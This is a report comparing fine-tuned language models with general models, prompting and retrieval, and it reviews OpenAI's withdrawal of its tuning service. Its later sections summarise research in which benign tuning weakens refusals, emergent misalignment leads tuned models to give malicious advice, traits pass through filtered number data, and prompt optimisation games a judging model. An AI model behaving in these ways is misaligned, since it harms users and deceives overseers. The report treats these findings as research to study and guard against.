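The largest reported gap, on relations between characters in fiction, calls for more caution because GPT-4o wrote the dataset's labels. The best tuned model scored 0.749 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.324, but the tuned model had learned to reproduce GPT-4o's labelling, including many labels that weren't on the official list. With only the official labels, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.440. On a dataset that Christou and Tsoumakas describe as human-annotated, the gap was smaller, at 0.917 to 0.832.

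Tuning can also go wrong on simple tasks. One tuned 3-billion-weight model scored only 0.277 on average because it kept answering with labels from a different dataset. Putting two examples in both the training and the test prompts fixed this. Without testing, a company might have deployed the broken version.

### Broad professional knowledge

In medicine, some specialised models do worse than the general models they resemble. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) compared two versions of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1: Meta's general version and UltraMedical, which was tuned on medical text. In one task, the model read a note from a patient's record and had to choose the right definition of a medical term from five. In the other, it had to decide whether a term in the note was jargon that a layperson probably wouldn't understand.

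| Task | General Llama | UltraMedical | Guessing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Choosing the definition | 76.1% | 74.1% | 20% |
| Recognising jargon | 58.8% | 53.1% | 50% |

The difference on definitions is small enough to be chance, but the difference on recognising jargon is not. In nearly every case where UltraMedical was wrong and the general model right, UltraMedical had called an ordinary word, such as "tablet" or "addiction", jargon. The ordinary words in this test came from a list of terms that experts had marked as hard for people with little education. Keng and Sun used software to reclassify a term as ordinary if its medical meaning was close to an everyday one in Wiktionary, so some of UltraMedical's errors agree with the experts who compiled the list.

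The models had the same prompts and no chance to reason, because the researchers read the probabilities of the answer letters directly. UltraMedical's makers hadn't tuned it for either task. Without changing the model's weights, the researchers then used 1,200 labelled examples to learn how much each part of the network should count towards the answer. This removed almost all the influence of two parts that favoured calling a word jargon, and UltraMedical's score for recognising jargon rose to 56.1%. The medical knowledge seems to have survived the tuning, which had left the model labelling too many words as jargon. The study can't show that medical tuning hurts in general, because it compared only one pair of models and had no control over how UltraMedical was trained. It does show that a "medical" label isn't enough reason to choose a model without testing the general version too.

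Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result with 17 small models in *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support*. Meta's general 8-billion-weight Llama 3 beat a medical version of the same model 59.7% to 57.2% on MedQA and 57.5% to 53.7% on Indian medical entrance questions. The medical version was very slightly more accurate on a task with medical abstracts. The set-up may not have suited every model, since Google's Gemma 2 scored 28% on MedQA, where guessing gives 25%. These findings don't contradict the Med-PaLM 2 result, because Google had tuned a much stronger model on MedQA's own training questions, which helps much more with MedQA than tuning on general medical text.

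The best recent result for tuning on professional knowledge comes from materials science. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *FrontierMat*, wrote 330 multiple-choice problems from real studies. One problem gives the measured strength of seven braided carbon-fibre materials and asks for that of an eighth. The researchers also adapted an open Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion weights, of which it uses about 3 billion for each token. They did this in three steps:

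1. Continued pre-training on 10.9 billion tokens, about four-fifths of them from materials science papers and the rest general text to protect the model's other abilities.
2. Supervised fine-tuning on 133,000 examples, of which 23,000 concerned materials.
3. Distillation from a copy of the model that could read the relevant evidence. The student saw only the question, so it had to learn to answer without the evidence. Separate add-ons covered atomic structure, microstructure and the behaviour of whole parts.

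| Model | FrontierMat score |
|---|---:|
| Qwen3.5, adapted | 55.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 51.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 47.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 45.0% |
| Qwen3.5, as released | 36.7% |

The adapted model and GPT-6 Astra are level, given the uncertainty in Astra's score (48.9% to 58.4%). Each general model ran at its highest reasoning setting, but none had examples or tools. This is a serious omission for users, because a general model with a search tool might find the published study. The result is still impressive for such a small model, which a laboratory could run on its own computers.

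The same team, which includes staff of a materials technology company, built both the test and the adapted model. It reports that no test problem or answer entered the training data. That doesn't exclude the papers behind the problems. The training collection contained about two million materials papers, and the team held back only those from 2026 onwards and a random 1% of the rest. The adapted model may therefore have read some of the results it was supposed to predict. (So may the general models.)

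The scoring probably also helped the adapted Qwen. On problems with several correct options, a model gets half a point for a correct but incomplete answer and nothing if it includes a wrong option, which rewards caution. Most of the general models often chose all the correct options and then added a wrong one. GPT-6 Astra did this on 19% of such problems and the adapted Qwen on 5%. Tuning raised Qwen's score on these problems from 16.1% to 38.3%. Its score on problems with a single correct answer rose less, from about 85% to 96%, judging by the published totals. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning when to leave an option out.

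But the adapted model also outscored the original Qwen under the same conditions on two materials tests made by other teams, by 14.0 points on MatSciBench and 8.6 on MSQA. Its average on six general tests stayed about the same, although it lost 2.3 points on one of them.

In an experiment with a much smaller Qwen model, distillation raised the score by 23.5 points on new problems that the team had generated in the same way as the training problems, but by only 2.5 points on FrontierMat. The two tests used different scoring rules, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. Even so, a company that tests its model on questions from the same source as its training data should expect a smaller improvement in real use than on that test.

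### Long, multi-step work

General ability should matter more in work with many steps, because a model has to plan, notice mistakes and deal with situations that no example covered. Miessler (2026), in *Why I Believe in SOTA Models Over Custom Ones*, extends this argument to jobs that look narrow, such as labelling emails or processing security alerts. He thinks these jobs draw on much more than one skill, which is why an experienced employee does them better than a novice. The relation extraction results are evidence against this for jobs with fixed labels, but GPT-4's 15-point lead over the specialised model on financial questions that required calculation supports it.

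Programming contests are the closest thing to long work in these comparisons. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) later won a simulated gold medal on the 2025 problems with gpt-oss-120b, a general open-weight model. They generated many solutions, grouped them by behaviour, ranked the groups and submitted from each in turn. o1-ioi used much the same procedure, so the hand-built software that o3 had seemed to make pointless was still useful with a weaker model.

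Tuning also remained useful. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning raised a model's score on the 2025 contest from 130 to 280, and reinforcement learning then added only 11 points. Five rounds of revising its solutions raised the model's score to 468, past the gold threshold of 438.3. Tuning more than doubled the score for a single attempt, but revision at test time added slightly more points than all the tuning. A general model had reached gold on the same contest about a year earlier.

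A tuned model's lead in contest programming is hard to keep because every leading developer wants that lead too. Programs can grade the answers, customers will pay for the skill, and the developers spend far more on such training than an outside team can. A lead should be easier to keep in a company's own long procedures, such as how it reviews a contract, because general developers have neither the documents nor the grading rules. Companies such as Harvey, which sells legal software, are now betting on this, but contest results can't show whether they are right.

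### How long does a lead last?

A rough estimate divides the tuned model's lead by the speed at which general models are improving on the same test:

$$T = \frac{L}{g}$$

$L$ is the tuned model's lead in points on the day it is ready, $g$ is the monthly gain of general models, and $T$ is the number of months until they catch up.

Take Med-PaLM 2 in May 2023. It led GPT-4 with an ordinary prompt by 86.5 − 81.4 = 5.1 points. GPT-3.5, the generation behind the first ChatGPT of November 2022, had scored 60.2%, and GPT-4 followed in March 2023. General models had therefore gained 21.2 points in about four months, or 5.3 a month, and

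$$T = \frac{5.1}{5.3} \approx 1 \text{ month.}$$

In fact Medprompt appeared six months later. The estimate assumes steady progress, but progress came in jumps. Med-PaLM 2 lost its lead to a better way of prompting GPT-4, rather than to a new general model, and past scores could hardly have predicted that. GPT-4's best score rose by 8.8 points between March and November, or 1.1 a month. Using that rate gives an estimate of 4.6 months, which is much closer, but it relies on the result that the estimate was meant to predict.

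The answer also depends on which general model is used for comparison. Singhal and colleagues mention that the base version of GPT-4 had already scored 86.1%. Med-PaLM 2 led that score by only 0.4 points, a gap that general models would close within two weeks at either rate of progress. A company should therefore measure its lead against the best general system it can assemble, and ignore any lead smaller than the test's uncertainty. By that standard, the adapted materials model has no measurable lead over GPT-6 Astra, so $T$ does not apply to it.

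General models keep improving while a team collects data and trains its own model, so a project that takes too long may have no lead by the time its model is ready. This happened with BloombergGPT. GPT-4 came out in the same month that Bloomberg announced its model, so on most of the tasks in the comparison, BloombergGPT never led the best general model.

For narrow tasks, the estimate can err in the other direction. The tuned Llama led GPT-5.4 by 12.8 points on relation extraction, a gap that general models would close in about a year if they gained one point a month. But if the remaining errors come from conventions found only in the training examples, $g$ may be close to zero once the models interpret the sentences correctly, and the lead could last for years. It could also disappear quickly if somebody wrote those conventions into the prompt.

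The formula also treats the tuned model as fixed, but a company that owns its examples can tune the next open-weight model on them. Each later round starts from a better model, and it costs less than the first because the labelled data and tests already exist. $T$ is then how long the company can wait before it must tune again to stay ahead. Buying the general model is probably cheaper if $T$ is two months, but the tuning may well pay for itself if $T$ is two years.

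## What does tuning add to prompts and retrieval, and what does it damage?

An insurer with thousands of graded claims can put the ones most similar to a new claim into the prompt, as Medprompt did with exam questions, or train a model on all of them. Models draw conclusions more flexibly from facts in the prompt than from facts learned in tuning, but tuning suits skills that take a lot of practice. Tuning can also damage abilities and safeguards unrelated to claims, and the insurer's own tests may not show it.

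### What weights and prompts can each do

A language model gives an answer $y$ to an input $x$ with probability $P(y \mid p, x; \theta)$, where $p$ stands for the instructions, examples and documents placed before the input, and $\theta$ for the weights. Prompting and retrieval change $p$, and tuning changes $\theta$. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that a model normally gives every sequence of tokens some probability, so strictly speaking, new behaviour is already possible without tuning. But tuning can turn a behaviour so rare that nobody would ever see it into the model's usual one. A prompt can do this only if some text triggers the behaviour and somebody finds that text.

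Tuning can also use far more examples than fit into a prompt, and the company doesn't pay to send them again with every request. But a prompt can change from one request to the next. A bank can include only the documents that the employee making the request may see, whereas everyone who uses a tuned model uses the same weights. A company can also read a prompt, compare versions and restore an earlier one.

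A prompt's effect can be hard to predict even when its text is easy to read. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) used software to search for harmless-looking additions that would make GPT-5 Mini worse at competition maths. The resulting prompt included the length of the Nile and the claims that honey never spoils and dolphins sleep with one eye open. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its responses with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of an answer.

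### Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

A model tuned on the sentence "B's mother is A" often can't say who A's son is, a failure researchers call the reversal curse. Models have little trouble with such questions when the sentence is in the prompt. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, 2025) measured the difference using invented facts, which pre-training couldn't have taught. They tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of these facts, put the same facts in the prompt of a copy without this tuning, and asked both the same questions.

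One set described fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". For some of them, the tuning data always gave the name before the description, while the test gave the description and asked for the name. The model with the facts in its prompt got nearly every answer right. The tuned model got almost none, although guessing among four names would have scored 25%. The tuning data described other celebrities in both orders, and the tuned model always preferred the names it had been trained to produce. Its low score therefore reflects this preference as well as a limited ability to reverse the facts it was tuned on.

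The gap was smaller in a made-up encyclopedia covering 110 categories of animals and objects with nonsense names. The tuned model did better than chance on reversed facts there, perhaps because related facts pointed to the same answer. Both methods did poorly on categories that had only one fact in the encyclopedia.

Lampinen and colleagues also found a remedy. They gave a model the training facts in a prompt, asked it to write rephrasings, reversals and conclusions, and added these to the tuning data. The tuned model then did about as well as the model with the facts in its prompt, and sometimes better. So a model can use facts stored in its weights if the training text presents them in enough ways. A company that tunes a model on its procedures manual should probably add questions, reversed statements and consequences to the training text.

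The experiments relied mainly on one 2024 model and on multiple-choice questions. For the largest datasets, the researchers put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt, partly because models began to confuse the facts as the prompt grew. Most companies couldn't fit all their documents into a prompt anyway, so they need retrieval to choose a few.

### Retrieval or medical tuning?

*MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) compared retrieval with tuning on the difficult task of writing the conclusions of 81 published meta-analyses. A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies of one medical question. The models included Gemma, a general open-weight model with 27 billion weights, and MedGemma, its medically tuned version. Three other language models scored each conclusion from 0 to 5 by comparing it with the published one.

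| What the model had to work with | Gemma | MedGemma | MedGemma's lead |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The title and its own memory | 1.77 | 2.17 | 0.40 |
| Five abstracts from each search | 2.37 | 2.68 | 0.31 |
| Ten abstracts from each search | 2.31 | 2.46 | 0.15 |
| All the right abstracts and no others | 2.58 | 2.72 | 0.14 |

When the models relied on memory, MedGemma, the medically tuned version of Gemma, scored 0.40 points higher than Gemma. Giving Gemma the right abstracts raised its score by 0.81 points. When both models had those abstracts, MedGemma still led, but the difference was no longer quite statistically significant (p = 0.054). Ha and colleagues concluded that improving retrieval may be a better use of resources than tuning.

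That conclusion rests on the last row of the table, where the models had every relevant abstract and nothing else, which no real search program achieves. In the middle rows, the models searched a collection of 25,000 abstracts, of which only 2,250 came from the meta-analyses. With five abstracts per search, MedGemma kept most of its lead. Medical tuning may therefore still help when the search misses something, but the researchers report no significance test for these rows. Nine people with training in pharmacy, biology or health science also scored 20 of the meta-analyses. They preferred MedGemma by similar margins, 0.43 points when the models answered from memory and 0.15 when they had the right abstracts, but with so few cases neither difference was significant.

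Choosing a stronger general model helped more than medical tuning did. Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 scored 2.90 from memory, more than MedGemma with every relevant abstract in front of it. (One of the three judges was another Gemini model, which may have favoured it.)

Retrieval can also introduce errors. When the researchers reversed the findings in the abstracts, every model reported the false findings as true, and scores fell to about 1, lower than when the models had only the title. A company that relies on retrieval therefore has to keep its documents correct, because the model is unlikely to notice the errors.

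### Rewriting the prompt or training with RL?

Someone who wants a model to get better at a task, rather than to know more, can still try the prompt first. GEPA automates the rewriting:

1. The software runs the current prompt on a few training tasks and records everything the model wrote, along with feedback such as error messages.
2. A language model reads the record, works out what went wrong and revises the prompt.
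3. The software tries the new prompt on the same tasks. If the score improves, it keeps the prompt and tests it on a separate set of tasks.
4. It picks the next prompt to revise at random from those that are best on at least one of these tasks, with better odds for prompts that lead on many.

The last step keeps the search from revising the same prompt indefinitely. In a test on four tasks, the search raised the average score by 12.4 points with this step, and by 6.1 points when it always revised the best prompt instead.

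Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method DeepSeek used for R1, on Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model. Each GRPO run used 24,000 attempts at a task, while GEPA used about 3,900 on average.

| Task | Before | After RL | After GEPA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer (checking claims against several documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
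| PUPA (using an outside model without revealing private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

GEPA's biggest wins came on tasks with several steps, where the useful lesson can be put into words. For HotpotQA, for instance, it wrote a prompt explaining how to search for whatever the first search had missed. RL did better on AIME, perhaps because no short advice makes a model much better at competition maths. But AIME has only 30 problems, so the six-point gap is about two problems.

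The comparison is relevant to a company that can run only a few thousand attempts. It doesn't show that rewriting a prompt would beat a long RL run, since DeepSeek's R1-Zero made 5.3 million attempts, about 220 times as many as each RL run in this comparison. The two methods also learned from different information. GEPA's language model read the whole record of an attempt, including explanations of what had gone wrong, while RL received only a score.

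A rewritten prompt also works on closed models that customers can't tune. GEPA raised the average score of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini from 53.0 to 65.2. Prompts it had written for Qwen3 8B, used unchanged, raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9.0 points. A LoRA add-on can't move to another model this way, because it consists of numbers to be added to one model's matrices. A company that expects to switch models every few months therefore has a strong reason to try rewriting the prompt first.

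Later results are mixed. According to *p1* (2026), GEPA barely improved two small Qwen models on reasoning tests, and its prompts tended to memorise the training problems. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) describes a newer prompt-writing method that beat GEPA on every task in its comparison, for less than $20 a run. Wahi warns against using such results to rank prompts and RL in general.

Automatic prompt rewriting, like RL, can satisfy the grader without improving performance on the task. In one commercial system that Wahi describes, a new prompt raised the share of explanations that a judging model accepted from 23.1% to 80.0%. The rewriting had added vocabulary that the judging model tended to accept, but the system identified defects no more accurately than before.

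### When is LoRA as good as full fine-tuning?

A company that decides to tune can usually use LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. Thinking Machines Lab, which sells tuning as a service, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama and Qwen models, using ranks from 1 to 512 (a higher rank means a larger add-on). In supervised fine-tuning on instructions and worked reasoning, LoRA learned as fast as full fine-tuning until the add-on reached its capacity, which took longer at higher ranks. After that, LoRA kept learning, but more slowly.

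LoRA's performance depends on its settings. Hu and colleagues originally recommended adding it only to the attention matrices, which the network uses to relate tokens to one another. This worked clearly worse than adding it to the other large matrices, which hold most of the weights, even when both versions trained about 250 million numbers. LoRA also needed a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) about ten times higher than full fine-tuning did, and it sometimes performed worse than full fine-tuning when each adjustment used many examples at once. A company that copies its settings from full fine-tuning may therefore wrongly conclude that LoRA doesn't work.

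A rough calculation shows how much room an add-on needs. Earlier research cited by Thinking Machines Lab found that networks can store about 2 bits of information per trained number. Memorising ordinary text takes at most about 1 bit per token. If a company has 10,000 examples with answers of 500 tokens each, or 5 million tokens, the add-on needs room for at most about 5 million bits. For a Llama model with 8 billion weights, even a rank-1 add-on has 3 million trained numbers, enough for about 6 million bits. Continued pre-training on 5 billion tokens of legal text could require 5 billion bits, but a rank-256 add-on to the same model has 700 million numbers and room for only about 1.4 billion bits. The real requirement is lower because the text contains repetition and much that the model already knows, but full fine-tuning has an advantage at this scale.

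RL needs much less room because the model learns so little from each attempt. Thinking Machines Lab gives an argument from information theory. Let $G$ be the adjustment to the weights after one attempt, $R$ the grading rule that the model is trying to satisfy, and $A$ the attempt's score relative to the others in its group. Everything in $G$ except $A$ comes from the model's own output, which contains no new information about the rule. The information $I$ that the adjustment carries about the rule is therefore limited by the information $H$ in the score:

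$$I(G; R \mid \text{history}) \le H(A) \le \log_2 B,$$

where $B$ is the number of different values the score can take. With only pass and fail, $B = 2$ and the limit is one bit per attempt, however long the attempt was.

In one experiment, the company trained Llama on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each, which supplied at most 320,000 bits of information. A rank-1 add-on, with 3 million numbers, had more than enough capacity to store this, and LoRA matched full fine-tuning. By the same count, R1-Zero's whole training run supplied at most 5.3 million bits. The company predicts that a small add-on could reproduce that run's results, but does not report trying this.

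These experiments measured prediction error and maths scores, so they don't settle whether the structural differences that Shuttleworth and colleagues found lead to different side effects.

### How does a model forget other skills?

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning can make a model better at sorting claims but worse at French, because the two skills share many of the same weights and nothing in the training data measures French. This kind of damage is common and is called catastrophic forgetting.

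The usual remedy is to mix in general data. Training then reduces

$$L = L_{\text{claims}} + \lambda L_{\text{general}},$$

where the two terms are the model's errors on claims and on general text, and $\lambda$ sets how much the second counts. An adjustment that harms French now raises the second term, provided the general text contains French. InstructGPT's developers recovered much of the loss from RL in this way, and the team behind FrontierMat kept general text in about a fifth of its continued pre-training. Lampinen and colleagues took the same precaution on a small scale, adding questions and answers to their invented encyclopedia so that the model wouldn't lose its ability to answer questions. Mixing makes training longer and protects only the skills that the extra data exercise, so a company has to decide in advance what it doesn't want to lose.

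Another approach, self-distillation fine-tuning, trains a model on its own answers, using expert examples as a guide. The method comes from researchers at MIT, and Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) recommends it for continual learning, where a model has to keep learning new tasks. The company, which sells a fine-tuning service, reports that a small Qwen model scored 42.9% on a test of tool use before tuning, 63.2% after ordinary supervised fine-tuning and 70.6% with this method. These scores measure only the new skill, so they don't show how much the model kept of its old ones.

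### Harmless data can weaken safety training

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and a customer's tuning can partly undo this by accident. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca's data, a benign collection of instructions and answers. They gave the tuned model 330 requests that developers' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4, acting as judge, gave 31.8% of the responses the worst possible harmfulness rating. They found similar declines in safety with Llama 2 and with other benign datasets.

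Qi and colleagues then mixed examples of refusals into the Alpaca data. The share of worst-rated responses fell to 21.8% with 250 refusals, 19.7% with 500, and 22.1% with 1,000. Adding refusals beyond a few hundred brought no further improvement, and the model remained less safe than before tuning. They suggest this is because its original safety training had included RL, while the repair used only supervised examples.

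The researchers offered two explanations for the decline. The model may forget its safety training, or training it to help with every request may weaken its habit of refusing some. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews more recent ideas. According to one, a safety-trained model's weights lie in a "safe basin", a region where small changes do little harm, and tuning pushes them out of it when the best weights for the customer's task lie elsewhere. Other work attributes the decline to particular features of the tuning data, such as its similarity to the data used in safety training. A filter for harmful content won't catch the problem, because the tuning examples are harmless.

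Safety damage from tuning matters little for a claims-sorting program that can only output one of twelve labels, but far more for a chatbot that talks to the public. A company that tunes such a chatbot should repeat the safety tests afterwards instead of relying on the developer's.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security weakness. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), the tuned model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear when they tuned on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The cause therefore seemed to be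 what the insecure code implied about the assistant writing it, rather than the code itself.

Wang and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, got the same effect by tuning models on bad advice about health, law, personal finance and other subjects. When asked for ways to make money quickly, GPT-4o tuned on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. They also got the effect by using RL to reward a reasoning model for wrong answers. This training gave the model only scores, with no examples of bad behaviour, which suggests that it already had some representation of a malicious character to draw on.

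The researchers looked for that character inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features. Some features became more active after tuning on bad examples, and one of these responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. When the researchers strengthened this feature in the original GPT-4o, the model gave malicious answers. When they weakened it in the tuned models, such answers became less common.

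Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character in pre-training. A malicious character would write insecure code or give bad advice, so strengthening that character is an easy way to make the tuning examples more probable, but it also makes the character's other behaviour more likely.

Most companies don't tune on thousands of deliberately bad answers. In OpenAI's experiments with mixed data, mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. Ordinary data written by people produced broad misalignment only when the model had also become slightly incoherent or was slightly misaligned to begin with. The damage looked easy to repair, since tuning on about 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all the malicious answers.

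Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, give reason to doubt such reassuring results. They tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Malicious answers to the standard questions stayed below 0.4% even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. But when the researchers changed the instructions to resemble the coding data, a model tuned on only 20% insecure code gave malicious answers 22.3% of the time. Some of the effect remained even at 5%, and tuning on up to 10,000 good conversations after the bad code did not remove it. OpenAI's most successful repair used secure code rather than general conversations, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other.

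A third remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour look acceptable, so that the model is less likely to learn it as a general trait. Anthropic has used it to train its own models. Dubiński and colleagues found that it removed the misalignment on standard questions, but that prompts similar to the added instruction could still bring it back. This happened less when the model was trained on its own responses or on examples that included reasoning. They also showed that tuning GPT-4.1 on the "educational" insecure code, which had seemed safe in 2025, led it to give malicious answers when the prompt resembled the training data.

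This matters to customers because most of the prompts a tuned model receives in use resemble its tuning data. A general safety test could miss such prompts, so the tests should include the company's own prompt formats.

Checking the data is sensible but can miss problems. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a model tuned on insecure code wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but training on the rest could still make another model misaligned. No reviewer could have spotted a problem in the remaining numbers, so a company that tunes on a model's outputs also needs to know how that model was trained.

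### Matching the method to the need

Retrieval is the natural choice for facts that change, since the company only has to replace a document. Tuning becomes more attractive when the model doesn't understand the field well enough to search for the right documents or interpret them. The two can then work together, as they did for MedGemma.

A format is often easiest to teach with a written rule. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) reports that GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score on a maths test from 85.2% to 90.8% in a single optimisation run. The new prompt mostly dealt with presentation, such as asking for exact values instead of decimals and showing how to mark a multiple-choice answer. Tuning is better for conventions that experienced staff follow but nobody can state fully, such as how a newspaper edits its headlines. A few hundred examples and a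 small LoRA add-on may be enough.

For a skill that the model performs unreliably, RL is the strongest option if a program can grade the attempts. An alternative that takes less compute is to collect many attempts from the model and use the correct ones for supervised fine-tuning. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compared the two on an artificial counting task, using the same small model, problems and grader. RL scored 8 to 11 percentage points higher. Repeating the fine-tuning method for three rounds closed about 30% of the largest gap. The experiment covered only one kind of task, but it suggests that RL's advantage comes from more than the correct answers it produces.

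Rewriting the maths prompt also cut the DeepSeek model's average response time from 66 seconds to 46, so speed depends partly on the prompt. Tuning can shorten prompts, but at $3 per million input tokens, removing 700 tokens saves only about a fifth of a cent per request. Tuning a small model to replace a big one saves more. With LoRA, a single server can also keep many add-ons in memory and use them at the same time, so a company with ten narrow tasks doesn't need to run ten separate models.

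## Why did OpenAI withdraw fine-tuning while other companies began to sell it?

OpenAI let customers tune its models for more than four years and was still recommending it to businesses in 2025. In May 2026 it closed the service to new customers, saying that its latest models rarely need tuning. Meanwhile, Thinking Machines Lab was building a business on tuning open-weight models, and Microsoft was expanding its tuning service. OpenAI's explanation is partly right, but its service was also limited to ageing models. The company never let the public tune GPT-5 or anything newer.

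### Tuning as a self-serve product

OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune GPT-3 in December 2021. According to OpenAI's *Customizing GPT‑3 for your application* (2021), customers saw benefits with fewer than 100 examples, and each doubling of the number of examples tended to improve results by a similar amount. Keeper Tax, which finds tax deductions for freelancers, added about 500 examples a week and raised its accuracy from 85% to 93%. Rachel Lim, the project's lead engineer, told EnterpriseAI (2021) that fine-tuning turned "a cool demo that you can show on Twitter" into a product good enough for paying users. GPT-3 was a base model, so these customers were probably paying in part for the kind of training that OpenAI later did itself.

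After ChatGPT, OpenAI sold tuning of finished models. OpenAI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates*, from August 2023, promises more reliable formatting, a consistent tone and better obedience to instructions. It prices a small job, with 100,000 tokens of examples and three passes through them, at $2.40. Later products cost more:

| What OpenAI tuned | Introduced | Price of training |
|---|---|---|
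| GPT-3.5 Turbo | August 2023 | $8 per million tokens |
| GPT-4, as a custom model | November 2023 | at least $2–3 million |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | $25 per million tokens |
| o4-mini, with RL | 2025 | $100 per hour |

Tuned models also cost more to use. A price table that developers discuss in *Tracking the finetuning cost* lists tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo at $3 per million input tokens and the ordinary version at $0.50. Input was six times as expensive, so a customer had to shorten its prompts by more than 83% to save any money on it. The job site Indeed shortened its prompts by 80%, which OpenAI says let it go from under one million messages a month to about 20 million. At the prices in the table, Indeed would still have paid a fifth more for input than with ordinary GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the savings presumably came from replacing a larger model. OpenAI also advertised tuning as a way to do this,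 since a tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo could match GPT-4 on some narrow tasks.

Fine-tuning also produced the best score at the time on SWE-bench Verified, a test made from real software problems. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) reports that the start-up Cosine solved 43.8% of the test after tuning GPT-4o on examples of software engineers at work.

The last addition was reinforcement fine-tuning, OpenAI's name for RL on a customer's own task. The customer uploads prompts and a grader, and the platform runs the training, according to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*. OpenAI began a limited trial in December 2024 and opened the service to verified organisations in 2025. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning updates* reports that one trial customer, Accordance, improved its model's performance on tax and accounting work by 40%. OpenAI charged by the hour of training, according to its *Billing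 guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API*, and halved the price for customers who shared their data to help improve future OpenAI models. These customers were therefore helping to train general-purpose models that might later make their tuned ones unnecessary.

### Custom models for large customers

In November 2023, OpenAI also began offering to build whole models for a few large organisations. According to OpenAI's *Custom models*, its researchers would modify every step of training, including further pre-training and reinforcement learning designed for the customer's field. Customers needed billions of tokens of their own data and got exclusive access to the resulting model. HubSpot's *You Can Now Build Your Own GPT* puts the minimum budget at $2 to $3 million.

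The best-known client was the legal software company Harvey. It had tried prompting, retrieval and ordinary tuning, but found that the models lacked enough knowledge of case law. OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024) describes how the two companies then trained a model on the equivalent of 10 billion tokens of legal material, with feedback from lawyers during post-training. OpenAI reports an 83% increase in factual responses, and lawyers preferred the new model's answers to GPT-4's 97% of the time.

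These figures are hard to interpret because OpenAI doesn't give the starting point for the 83% increase or say whether GPT-4 had retrieved cases in its prompt for the comparison with lawyers. An 83% increase could mean going from 50% to 91.5% or from 10% to 18.3%. Training on 10 billion tokens of new text probably did add case law to Harvey's model, but the published results don't show how much of the improvement a good search program would have provided.

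SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company, bought a less drastic service in which OpenAI's staff helped tune GPT-4 over several weeks. The tuned model was 33% more accurate than GPT-4 at identifying what customers wanted, and satisfaction scores rose from 3.6 to 4.5 out of 5. OpenAI predicted that "the vast majority of organizations" would develop customised models.

OpenAI gave similar advice a year later in *AI in the Enterprise*, a 2025 guide for businesses. The guide compares a GPT model to a store-bought suit and fine-tuning to a tailored one, and includes customising and tuning models among its seven lessons. Its main example is Lowe's, a chain of home improvement shops, which tuned GPT-3.5 on product data and labelled products 20% more accurately.

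By then OpenAI was charging its largest clients much more. The Decoder's *OpenAI is charging at least $10 million per client*, which relies on reporting by The Information, describes OpenAI engineers working inside client organisations to adapt GPT-4o to the clients' data and build applications around it. Clients included the US Department of Defense and Grab, a Southeast Asian technology company.

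### The withdrawal

OpenAI set out the end of self-serve tuning in stages:

- From 7 May 2026, organisations that had never tuned a model could not start.
- From 2 July 2026, organisations that had not used a tuned model in the past 60 days could no longer train one.
- On 6 January 2027, the remaining customers lose the ability to start new training jobs.
- On 14 January 2027, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 shut down, along with their smaller versions and every model that customers have tuned from them.

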